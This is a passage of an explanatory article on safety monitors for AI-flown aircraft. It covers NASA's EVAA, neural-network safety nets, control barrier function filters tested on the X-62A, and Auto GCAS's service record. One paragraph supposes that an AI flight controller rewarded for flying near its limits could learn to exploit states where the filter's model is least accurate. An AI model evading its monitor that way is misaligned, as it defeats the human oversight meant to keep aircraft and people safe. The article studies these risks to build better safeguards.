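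The numbers needed for this calculation are hard to get. To show with 95% confidence that a layer fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 demands without a failure. If the AI issued one unsafe command per 1,000 flight hours, that would take 30 million flight hours. A simulator could generate the demands much faster, but only for situations that somebody had thought to simulate. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, acknowledge that it is difficult to assess how well run-time monitoring and related techniques work. The calculation is better for finding which fault matters most than for proving that a design meets its target.

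### When two monitors want opposite manoeuvres

When an aircraft faces several dangers at once, its monitors may call for conflicting maneuvers, such as a right turn to avoid a mountain and a left turn to avoid another aircraft. NASA's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), the drone project behind the ASTM standard, was designed to settle such conflicts.

EVAA has a small monitor for each danger, such as the ground, other aircraft or the edge of the permitted airspace. Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA, argued in Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021) that a single large monitor for all the dangers would become as difficult to certify as an AI system. Each of EVAA's monitors requests a manoeuvre and rates how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control. A component called the Moral Compass gives control of the aircraft to the monitor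 with the highest rating.

The ratings come from a separate set of *rules of behaviour*. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, these put people's safety above property, and property above the mission. In an invented example, the rules might rate leaving the permitted airspace at 2, losing the drone at 6 and hitting an aircraft with people on board at 10. The drone would then leave its airspace to avoid a hill, but would hit the hill if that were the only way to miss the aircraft. A regulator could change the ratings, for example for flights over a city, without anyone rewriting the monitors.

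This makes the choice predictable and lets people debate the priorities before the flight, but the priorities are still hard to set. For example, someone has to decide how to rank a doubtful collision warning against an almost certain crash into a hillside. If the choice depends only on the ratings, the winning manoeuvre may also steer the aircraft away from the worse danger and straight into the other one. The winning monitor should, where possible, choose a manoeuvre that avoids both.

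Skoog said that the EVAA team used the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and restricted airspace. Engineers therefore have much less to check, and can add protection against a new danger with a few lines of code. But an error in the shared code could affect every monitor that uses it, so the monitors perform separate functions but are not fully independent.

The pandemic prevented the team from completing its flight tests, so the evidence for EVAA comes mainly from simulators. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, the project's 2021 report, states that EVAA could resolve conflicts between several hazards. NASA reports that EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate far above the standards then under consideration for small drones. These results are promising, but a simulator reproduces only the sensor faults and aircraft behaviour that its designers put into it.

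Skoog now works with the defence company Shield AI on a similar layer of several monitors for Hivemind, its AI for flying aircraft. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025), the company's own account, describes a test in August 2025 in which Hivemind steered a remote-controlled aircraft towards simulated terrain and the layer intervened to prevent the impact. In a November test, a light aircraft avoided both terrain and traffic to its right by turning left and climbing. The tests show that the approach can work outside a simulator, but Logan doesn't report how many attempts, failures or needless interventions there were.

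### A list of the network's known mistakes

For a few functions, engineers can correct an AI's answers without a trigger threshold or a recovery manoeuvre. The *safety nets* that Christensen and colleagues built for collision avoidance, described earlier, use a stored list of the network's mistakes to correct its answers before the pilot sees them. Nothing has to take over from the network, so there is no risk of switching too late and no need to hand control back.

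The team built one safety net for advice to turn and another for advice to climb or descend. They trained and tested the networks on the same data, every encounter in the original table, because the aim was to memorise the table. Testing on the training data would normally be a serious mistake, since a network can memorise that data and fail on anything new.

| | Turning | Climbing or descending |
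|---|---|---|
| Encounters in the table | About 2.2 million | About 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mistakes in the list | About 7,500 | About 810,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MB | 1.4 MB |
| Size of the list | 1.5 MB | 221.4 MB |

Together, the networks and list take about 5 MB for turning and 223 MB for climbing or descending, compared with at least 4 GB for a table that engineers had already reduced. A worse network would be just as safe on these encounters but would need a longer list. On a desktop processor, the software took less than a twentieth of a millisecond per answer, while the real system updates its advice about once a second.

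The guarantee covers only the encounters in the table. The turning table has 41 directions for the other aircraft, about nine degrees apart, and the software rounds the actual direction to the nearest one. The original system instead blends the values of neighbouring entries, so the two can give different advice for encounters that fall between entries. An earlier study of safety nets proved agreement across continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and for the moment when the aircraft are closest.

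The simplified problem is also much smaller than the real one. In the turning version, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the full standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full turning table would be roughly 10,000 times larger for each network, so their file sizes are a poor guide to what a certified system would need.

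A safety net also cannot protect against a wrong measurement. If a faulty sensor places the other aircraft on the left when it is on the right, the network and the list receive the same false position. The software may then give exactly the advice in the original table, but for the wrong position.

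## How a safety filter computes when to intervene

Most dangers have no table of correct answers, so a safety monitor has to calculate many times a second whether the vehicle can still escape. Engineers can write this calculation mathematically and prove that, under certain assumptions, a vehicle that follows it never crosses its limits. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report testing such a system on a modified F-16 fighter by asking the pilot to try to break the limits.

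### Why staying inside a limit is not enough

The calculation starts from the vehicle's *state*, a list of numbers such as its position, speed and bank angle. Engineers call this list x and choose a function h(x) that turns it into one number, the safety margin. The *safe set* contains every state where h(x) ≥ 0.

The hard part is choosing h. If a drone must not cross a boundary straight ahead, the obvious choice is its distance from the boundary. But the drone may be on the right side of the boundary and moving too fast to stop, like the car two feet from a wall described earlier. The margin therefore has to allow for the stopping distance. For a drone at distance d and speed v that can brake at a rate a:

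h = d − v² ÷ 2a.

The table uses a drone that can brake at 5 metres per second squared.

| Distance to boundary | Speed | Stopping distance | Margin h | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 60 m | Safe |
| 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 0 m | Must brake fully now |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | −10 m | Has not crossed, but certainly will |
| 30 m | 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | Safe |

Hobbs and colleagues call all the states that currently break no limit the *constraint set*, which includes the drone's state in the third row. The safe set is smaller. Once a vehicle is in it, its motors or control surfaces can always carry out some command that keeps it there.

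The size of the safe set depends on what the vehicle can do. If the drone could brake only half as hard, it would need 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, and many states that were safe would become unsafe. No filter can protect a vehicle outside the largest possible safe set. Engineers often use a smaller set because it is easier to calculate, but the filter then intervenes in some situations that the vehicle could still have escaped by itself.

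### Using a formula or simulating the escape

The drone's margin has a simple formula because the drone moves in a straight line and brakes at a constant rate. *Explicit* monitoring relies on such a formula. Engineers derive it before the flight, and the onboard computer only has to insert the current numbers. An aircraft that can bank, climb and slow down at the same time rarely has such a formula. The known methods for calculating its safe set may take far too much computing or produce a set much smaller than the true one.

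*Implicit* monitoring uses forward prediction instead. From the current state, the computer simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a turn away from the boundary. The simulated path must stay within every limit and end in a state where the vehicle can remain safely, such as a hover for a drone or a circle for an aeroplane, which can't stop in the air. The end state matters because the simulation covers only a short time, and an aircraft that misses a mountain but flies into a closed valley could still crash after the simulated period.

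Prediction lets engineers account for changes, such as a new permitted area or a heavier load, by updating the simulation instead of recalculating the whole safe set. However, the computer checks the simulated path only at separate moments. A jet flying at 200 metres per second covers 100 metres between checks half a second apart, and could clip the corner of a forbidden area in that distance. Engineers can reduce this risk by widening the margin or checking more often, though more frequent checks take more computing.

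The software that proposes escape paths doesn't have to be trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that tests each proposed path and stores the latest one that passed. If the next proposal fails, the vehicle can fall back on the stored path. An AI could therefore propose the paths, provided that the monitor's simulation is accurate and the vehicle can follow the stored path.

### Replacing a command or adjusting it

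When the margin is nearly gone, a switching system replaces the AI function's command with the backup manoeuvre. A safety filter changes the command only as far as necessary. Many filters do this with a *control barrier function*, a margin h that comes with a rule about how fast it may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h).

Engineers choose the function α, which is zero when the margin is zero and grows with the margin. A vehicle with plenty of margin may use it up quickly, but must use it more slowly as it shrinks. When the margin is zero, it can't shrink any further, so the vehicle can't leave the safe set. h qualifies as a control barrier function only if the vehicle has at least one achievable command that obeys the rule everywhere in the safe set.

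Suppose engineers choose α(h) = 0.5 × h for the drone, so that its margin may shrink each second at a rate of no more than half its current size. The distance to the boundary falls at the drone's speed v. If the drone also accelerates at a rate u, its stopping distance grows by v × u ÷ a each second. The margin therefore changes at a rate of −v × (1 + u ÷ a), and the rule becomes:

u ≤ a × (0.5 × h ÷ v − 1).

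In the next table, the drone is flying at 20 metres per second, and its AI function commands a gentle acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. Each row is a separate case.

| Distance | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | Filter's command | Switching system's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 | +1 | +1 |
| 80 m | 40 m | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 | −2.5 | +1 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

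The filter intervenes earlier and more gently than the switching system, which leaves the AI function in control until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. Engineers can make the filter behave more like the switching system by raising α. With 2 × h instead of 0.5 × h, the drone could hold its speed until it was 50 metres from the boundary, but would then have to brake more abruptly. Filters built directly on a safe set typically act only at its edge, so *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a single setting for adjusting how early and how gently they intervene.

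The rule would not work if h were just the distance to the boundary. That distance shrinks at the drone's current speed whatever the AI function commands, since a command to brake takes time to change the speed, so the rule would not restrict the command. Including the stopping distance in h solves the problem here, and more elaborate barrier functions handle cases where a command acts through more intermediate steps.

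An aircraft takes several commands at once, such as how fast to roll and how hard to pull up, and many combinations may be safe. The filter looks for the one closest to the AI function's request:

minimise (distance between the command and the request)², while obeying the rule for every limit.

For most models of vehicles, each limit rules out the commands on one side of a straight line. This makes finding the closest permissible command a *quadratic program*, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. That command may still be of little use to the AI function. For example, if the AI keeps steering the drone straight at the boundary, the filter will stop the drone there. Several limits together may also leave no permissible command, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller ready.

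Engineers can combine either way of calculating the margin with either way of intervening. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) describes the four combinations, which need different preparation.

| | Switch to a backup | Adjust the command |
|---|---|---|
| Formula from before the flight | A safe set and a backup manoeuvre | A safe set, but not necessarily a backup |
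| Prediction during the flight | A backup manoeuvre and a safe end state | The same, plus how small changes in the state would alter the predicted path |

Hobbs and colleagues simulated all four on a problem much like the drone's, with a controller that always demanded full acceleration towards an obstacle. The two switching systems behaved almost identically. So did the two filters, which kept slightly farther from the limit than the switching systems. On a problem this simple, the choice between formula and prediction had little effect on the vehicle's motion and mattered mainly to the engineers.

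### How Guardrails blends two commands

A filter that uses prediction suits aircraft well, but calculating how small changes would alter the predicted path takes a lot of computation. Singletary and colleagues describe an aircraft with eight numbers: three angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and *load factor*, the g-force that presses the pilot into the seat. Tracking how a change in each number affects all eight would add 64 quantities to the simulation. Their method, Guardrails, avoids this by blending the pilot's command with the backup command instead of searching for the safe command closest to the pilot's.

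Guardrails first simulates the backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude in whichever direction is shorter. At each moment of the simulated turn, it calculates the margin to every limit and keeps the smallest. It then takes the worst value along the whole path, including a check that the turn ends in a safe state:

h = min(smallest margin during the turn, margin at the end of the turn).

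If h is zero or more, the backup manoeuvre would keep the aircraft within its limits. Guardrails uses h to set λ, the backup's share of the command:

λ = exp(−β × max(0, h))

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The constant β determines how close the aircraft can get before the backup has much influence. Suppose β is 0.01 per foot and the aircraft is flying with its wings nearly level above an altitude floor. About 1 g would keep the nose where it is. The pilot commands 0.5 g to lower the nose, and the backup commands 1.5 g to raise it.

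| Worst predicted margin | λ | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 0.007 | 0.51 g |
| 100 ft | 0.37 | 0.87 g |
| 0 ft | 1 | 1.5 g |

The margin is the jet's clearance above the floor at the lowest point of the simulated escape, so a diving jet could be 1,500 feet above the floor and have a margin of only 100 feet. At a margin of 500 feet, the pilot would hardly notice the filter. At 100 feet, the nose still drops, but much more slowly than the pilot wants. The two commands balance at 69 feet, and below that the nose begins to rise.

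A blended command, such as two-thirds dive and one-third recovery, may still use up margin. The method is safe because the backup's share grows as the margin shrinks, and at zero margin the aircraft flies only the backup manoeuvre, which the simulation has just shown to stay within the limits. Singletary and colleagues prove that the method is safe for their model of the aircraft.

A disadvantage of blending is that λ depends on the state of the aircraft and not on the pilot's command. If the pilot commands a climb away from the floor, a filter that picks the nearest safe command would leave that command unchanged, whereas Guardrails would still mix in 37% of the backup at a margin of 100 feet. In the flight tests λ fell quickly once the pilot steered away from a limit, so the disadvantage seems to have been small.

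### How much room a jet needs to turn

The backup manoeuvre largely determines how early a filter has to act. In a level turn, an aircraft's turn radius is:

radius = speed² ÷ (g × tan(bank angle)).

A jet flying at 200 metres per second and banked at 60 degrees turns with a radius of 40,000 ÷ (9.81 × 1.73), or about 2.4 kilometres. If it is heading straight at a *geofence*, the edge of its permitted airspace, it has to turn through 90 degrees to fly alongside it, and the turn brings it one full radius closer. It must therefore start turning at least 2.4 kilometres away, and earlier still to allow for the time it takes to bank. If rolling into the turn takes two seconds, the jet needs up to 400 metres more.

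| Bank angle | Load factor in a level turn | Turn radius at 200 m/s | Time for a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.2 g | 7.1 km | 55 s |
| 60° | 2 g | 2.4 km | 18 s |
| 75° | 3.9 g | 1.1 km | 9 s |

A steeper bank lets the aircraft turn in much less room but puts more force on the pilot and the airframe. If the aircraft may not exceed 4 g, it can't turn much more tightly than in the last row. A limit that protects the pilot can therefore make the filter intervene farther from the fence.

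The distance needed to turn depends just as much on the direction of approach. A jet that approaches the fence at an angle of 30 degrees and banks at 60 degrees needs only about 320 metres to turn parallel to it. One kilometre would be more than enough for this jet but far too little for one flying straight at the fence, so a fixed warning distance would trigger too early for some approaches or too late for others. Simulating the turn takes the heading into account automatically.

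### Testing the limits in a modified F-16

The team tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base between September 9 and 20, 2024. They used the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that can run experimental flight-control software. Over five flights, they completed 14 test points, each a planned trial of one or more limits. They believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. Guardrails had previously stopped a small quadrotor flying at more than 100 kilometres per hour before it reached a geofence.

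| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick and asked for far more than 4 g | Guardrails kept the command within the limits, but the measured load factor briefly passed them by fractions of a g |
| 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed between them but bounced gently near a limit |
| Geofence | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the fence and stayed outside the restricted area |
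| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once in a shallow descent | The aircraft banked to about 60 degrees and stayed above the floor |
| Geofence, altitude and g | Made repeated attempts, in one test for ten minutes | The altitude and geofence limits held, with slight g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate. This is fair for the geofence and altitude limits but generous for the g limits, since even a brief overshoot is a failure under the ASTM standard. The overshoot put nobody in danger, because an F-16 can turn at nearly 9 g, but it could be dangerous if the limit were the load at which a wing breaks.

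The overshoots came from a deliberate simplification. Guardrails limited the load factor it commanded, on the assumption that the aircraft would approach this value smoothly without passing it. The real controls respond in a more complicated way. The team could set the command limit slightly below the real limit, or use a better model of the controls.

The bouncing happened because λ kept rising and falling as the pilot pushed towards the limit and the backup pushed back. A stronger backup response would reduce it, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits. There would be less reason for this compromise if an AI function were flying. The tests also showed that Guardrails began to act rather far from the altitude floor. The aircraft sometimes lost speed rapidly too, and the filter did nothing to prevent this.

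The X-62A had other protections besides Guardrails. According to The Air Current, a separate system of "safety trips", dating from the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. According to Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight*, a safety pilot is always on board to disengage the test system. These layers made it reasonable to let a pilot deliberately try to exceed the limits. Independent tests would still be useful, because Singletary heads 3Laws, which turns this kind of research into products.

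### A pilot took the place of the AI

In all 14 tests, Guardrails supervised a human pilot, not an AI. The same mathematics applies to both, because a command is a set of numbers whatever its source, and the proof only requires that the commands do not jump in response to tiny changes in the aircraft's state. A pilot trying to break the limits is also a harder test than an AI function that is behaving well.

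But pilots test the limits at human speed and with maneuvers that pilots would think of, whereas an AI function might reverse its commands many times a second. If developers trained it with the filter in place and rewarded it for flying close to the limits, it might also learn to seek out the combinations of speed, bank and pitch at which the filter's model is least accurate. The 2024 tests provide little evidence about either risk.

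*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) provides some evidence from simulation. It tests an earlier filter on a detailed model of the X-62A, with a neural network as the flight controller. AI has since flown the real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled interceptions of a live target over eight flights.

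The Air Force has also begun testing the combination. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes April 2026 trials that put an outside supplier's autonomous agent on the X-62A and tested safety rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within set limits. Kohler doesn't identify the software behind these rules or report how well they worked. The case for Guardrails as a check on AI in a real jet therefore still rests mainly on simulation and on the argument that the source of a command makes no difference.

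### What the guarantee depends on

A safety proof applies to a mathematical model of the aircraft. It holds for the real aircraft only if the model is accurate enough, the sensors measure its state correctly, the computer and controls respond in time, and the backup manoeuvre works.

If the drone that should be able to brake at 5 metres per second squared can manage only 4, it needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. A switching system that waits until the drone is 40 metres from the boundary will let it cross at about 9 metres per second, even though every calculation was correct. Guardrails simplifies the jet to a single point that always flies exactly where its nose is pointing. Singletary and colleagues argue that this is good enough in practice, since filters with even cruder models have kept drones and walking robots safe. The g overshoots show that whether a model is good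 enough also depends on which limit the filter has to enforce.

Engineers can design the filter to allow for the expected error. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) does this for a controller that is still adjusting to the real vehicle. The filter calculates safety for a known reference model and adds a margin for how far the vehicle may differ from that model.

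Errors in the measured state cause errors in the margin. If the drone's measured position is wrong by 15 metres, so is h. An error in measured speed has a larger effect the faster the vehicle flies, because stopping distance depends on the square of the speed. A drone whose instruments show 20 metres per second when it is flying at 22 needs about eight metres more to stop than the filter expects. Researchers are still working on how to handle measurement errors in filters that use prediction, for example in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026). Delays in the filter and controls also reduce the margin, as they do for the trigger threshold described earlier.

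Guardrails also leaves out wind. If a wind of 20 metres per second blows towards the geofence during the jet's 18-second quarter turn, it carries the jet about 370 metres closer to the fence than the simulation predicts. Guardrails repeats the simulation as the aircraft moves, so it can detect that the margin is shrinking too fast, but this doesn't help once the aircraft is already in its tightest permitted turn.

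A *robust* control barrier function deals with wind by requiring the safety rule to hold for every disturbance within a chosen range. The range contains infinitely many possible disturbances, but Hobbs and colleagues explain that if it has flat sides, like a box, the computer only has to check its corners. The guarantee holds for any wind inside the box, but not for stronger gusts. A bigger box is safer, but if engineers always allowed an extra 370 metres for wind, the filter would turn jets away unnecessarily on calm days.

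The assumptions behind the backup manoeuvre are probably the easiest to overlook. Guardrails assumes that the aircraft is upright and can complete a level turn, which may not be true after an engine failure or with ice on the wings. The turn also ends with the aircraft flying away from the geofence, which is safe if there is one straight fence, but in a closed area the aircraft would eventually reach the other side. Flying in a circle would solve this if the area is large enough, but at 200 metres per second and a 60-degree bank the circle would be 4.7 kilometres across. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* acknowledges that finding suitable backup manoeuvres and end states still needs significant research.

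Finally, a correct equation can become faulty software. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) notes that advanced filters are difficult to write by hand, and its team built a software framework to make this easier. Hobbs and colleagues suggest proving each component separately and writing down its assumptions. For instance, the navigation system might guarantee a position accurate to within 15 metres, and the monitor might guarantee safety as long as that holds. If the receiver then loses accuracy, engineers know which guarantee has failed, and the aircraft can slow down or stay farther from its limits.

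### When a neural network calculates the margin

Finding a good barrier function for a complicated vehicle is hard, so some researchers train a neural network to do it. Like any learned monitor, the network then needs checking, because it may give a positive margin in a state from which the vehicle can't escape.

There are too many possible states to test the network's answers in all of them. With 100 values for each of the eight numbers in the Guardrails model, there would be 10¹⁶ combinations. But a vehicle visits only a tiny fraction of these on any one trip. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that calculates the region the vehicle could reach in the next short interval and checks the network only there. If the monitor finds an error, it can trigger a fail-safe response before the vehicle reaches that region.

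The method worked in a case study of one satellite approaching another, but it has two conditions. The predicted region must contain the vehicle's actual future path, which it would not if a gust exceeded the predicted range. The computer must also finish each check before the next observation arrives, which an overloaded processor would fail to do.

Wabersich and colleagues use learning more cautiously. They provide an exact filter with a proof, and a learned approximation for computers too slow to run the exact filter. The proof doesn't cover the approximation, so an operator who installs it loses the formal guarantee.

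## What automatic ground collision avoidance has shown in service

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which pulls fighter jets out of dives before they hit the ground, has the clearest service record of any independent constraint layer. It protects against human pilots' mistakes and blackouts. In a run-time assurance design, an AI function would take the pilot's place, so the record is only partial evidence of how well such a layer would restrain an AI.

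Automatic ground collision avoidance is designed to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of the US Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Some pilots lose track of which way is up while flying in cloud, and others concentrate too long on a target. A hard turn can also drain blood from a pilot's brain and cause a blackout. The blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

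An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning or approve a manoeuvre. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Pentagon study in 2005–06 found the rate of crashes into the ground had not fallen despite numerous ground warning systems. The systems also gave too many false warnings, and some pilots turned the warnings off.

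### From a dive to a pull-up

Suppose an F-16 is diving towards a ridge while its pilot searches the sky for another aircraft. The navigation system locates the jet on a digital terrain map. The computer predicts the path the jet would follow if it began to recover and compares that path with a profile of the nearby ground. As long as the path clears the ground, the collision avoidance system does nothing.

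According to Edwards AFB, the autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches the profile. It rolls the jet upright, then pulls up at about 5 g until the jet clears the terrain. The roll has to come first because pulling back in an inverted jet would steepen the dive. The system then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it.

Two arrowheads, or *chevrons*, appear at the sides of the pilot's head-up display and move towards each other as the danger grows, meeting when the pull-up begins. Pilots who realise they are disoriented can act sooner by pressing a button that activates a separate function, the Pilot-Activated Recovery System, which rights the aircraft.

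The F-22 has a cruder form of automatic ground collision avoidance. Its pilot sets a minimum altitude before or during the flight, and the software treats that altitude as the ground, regardless of the actual terrain.

### The last moment at which a pilot would pull up

Earlier efforts to prevent unwanted alarms had relied on height above the ground. The Auto GCAS team used time instead, and in 1997 it ran flight tests with Sweden to find out how late pilots were willing to start a recovery. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify recoveries begun earlier or later than intended.

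Niedober and colleagues report that pilots accept an automatic recovery as long as it uses much of the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre and begins no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which such a recovery would still miss the ground. The 1.5 seconds can be the same for every type of aircraft, because the predicted recovery already accounts for how sharply each one can turn.

A simplified calculation shows why a fixed height would not work. If a jet flies at speed v with its wings level and pulls up at 5 g, the height it loses is:

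height lost = (v² ÷ g) × ln[(5 − cos(dive angle)) ÷ 4].

The table assumes flat ground and constant speed, and leaves out the time the jet needs to roll upright and build up to 5 g.

| Dive angle | Speed | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in 1.5 s before it | Earliest acceptable start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 200 m/s | 16 m | 52 m | 68 m |
| 30° | 200 m/s | 134 m | 150 m | 284 m |
| 30° | 300 m/s | 302 m | 225 m | 527 m |
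| 60° | 200 m/s | 480 m | 260 m | 740 m |

A system that always acted at 300 metres would annoy the pilot in the first row by acting too early, and would act too late to save the pilot in the last row. The recovery also has to be a hard pull-up. In the 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, a gentle 2 g pull-up would lose 513 metres, compared with 134 metres at 5 g. It would have to start almost four seconds before the last moment for a 5 g recovery, which most pilots would find far too early.

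The engineers must also fit any allowance for errors within the 1.5 seconds. If the map and the navigation system together could be wrong by 50 metres in height, the computer must start the recovery 50 metres higher. That uses half a second of this time in the 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second, and more than 1.4 seconds in the 10-degree dive. A system that must act late therefore needs accurate maps.

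### Why preventing every crash comes third

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains the designers' three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The first means the system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the jet or its pilot, or create a new danger. The second means it must stay out of the way while pilots fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight or fly in close formation.

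*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb et al., 2011) also ranks avoiding nuisance activations above recovering the aircraft. One reason is that a sudden 5 g pull-up in close formation could send the jet into its neighbour, and in combat it could spoil an attack or expose the pilot to fire.

The other reason is that pilots can switch the system off. In a hypothetical example, a version that can prevent 98 of every 100 crashes when it is on prevents about 93 if pilots leave it on 95% of the time. A more cautious version that can prevent all 100 prevents only 67 if it pulls up needlessly so often that pilots switch it off a third of the time.

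Real emergencies are also far rarer than deliberate low flying. Auto GCAS saved about 12 F-16s in its first seven and a half years, on a fleet of roughly 600 equipped jets, or about one save for every 375 jet-years of service. If it pulled up needlessly once a year in each jet, pilots would experience about 375 needless pull-ups for every save.

The US Navy has used similar reasoning for its older F/A-18 Hornets. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes a system that first warns the pilot and takes control only if the pilot does not respond. Testers used 16 of its 64 test flights to check that it would not issue false warnings or pull up needlessly over desert and mountains.

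### How many jets and pilots it has saved

By the end of testing in 2010, Auto GCAS had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. The Air Force began using it on operational F-16s in 2014.

In one of the best-known saves, a student pilot blacked out in 2016 during a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor repeatedly called for him to recover. The system rolled the jet upright and began the pull-up, and the student regained consciousness in time to help complete it.

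In the newest official total, from April 2022, the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The Aviationist was still quoting that total in November 2025, so it may well be out of date. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA, gives a lower figure in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and an earlier one in a news release about a report to Congress.

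| Who counted | When | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airman Magazine | May 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| AFRL news release | After a save in July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| AFRL web page | Undated | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | Undated | 12, all F-16s | 13 |
| Air Force Safety Center | April 2022 | 15, including 3 F-22s | Not given |

Some of the counts differ only because they were made on different dates. From 2020 on, the counts of pilots are one higher than the counts of aircraft, presumably because one of the F-16s had two seats. The disagreement about the F-22s is harder to resolve. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes the three events.

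In June 2020, a disoriented pilot over Alaska rolled almost upside down in cloud, and the system recovered the jet about 2,600 feet above the ground. In March 2021, the system took over from a pilot diving at about 800 miles per hour, 4,520 feet above the Pacific. In December 2016, it only sounded an alert, and the pilot pulled up. The Safety Center counts all three incidents as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only the Alaska recovery.

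Lockheed Martin lacked the data for its usual analysis and relied on a separate Pentagon review, which confirmed only the Alaskan save. The F-22's fixed floor also makes it harder to judge whether the system prevented a crash. The system acts when the jet is about to go below an altitude that the pilot chose, which doesn't prove that the jet was about to crash. In the 2021 dive, the jet would have hit the water in about six seconds if neither the pilot nor the system had pulled up, but the pilot might have noticed in time.

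AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a design figure based on past accidents. If these deaths make up 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths, the system could prevent about 74% of the total. To check the 98% figure in service, the Air Force would have to compare the saves with crashes that the system should have prevented but didn't. The published totals include neither those crashes nor needless pull-ups.

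The evidence still suggests that the system works well. The Air Force had expected it to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. Within eight years it had saved 12 F-16s and more than 10 lives. Kevin Price, an AFRL specialist and former F-16 pilot, said it had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the first F-16 models to receive it.

### Crashes it could not prevent

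Auto GCAS does not protect against collisions with other aircraft. According to AFRL, mid-air collisions account for about 24% of F-16 losses, or historically about one jet a year. Engineers successfully tested a system for avoiding both ground and mid-air collisions in 2017, but around 2021 it still lacked a secure, fast data link through which jets could exchange their positions.

Many other pilots died in aircraft that didn't have the system. One was Major Aaron George, who crashed in 2001 with a photographer on board. According to Air Force Reserve Command, he belonged to the squadron that later tested Auto GCAS on the F-16, and the squadron's commander said the system could have saved them both. In October 2024, a Navy EA-18G Growler hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. The Navy has acknowledged that automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes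 over two decades, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025).

Airman Magazine reports that the system worked by the early 1990s, but that the programme stopped because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so it could not show how often each kind of accident happened. When he added them, the case for the system became clear. Attitudes may also have contributed to the delay. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, reports that some decision-makers believed that good pilots don't crash.

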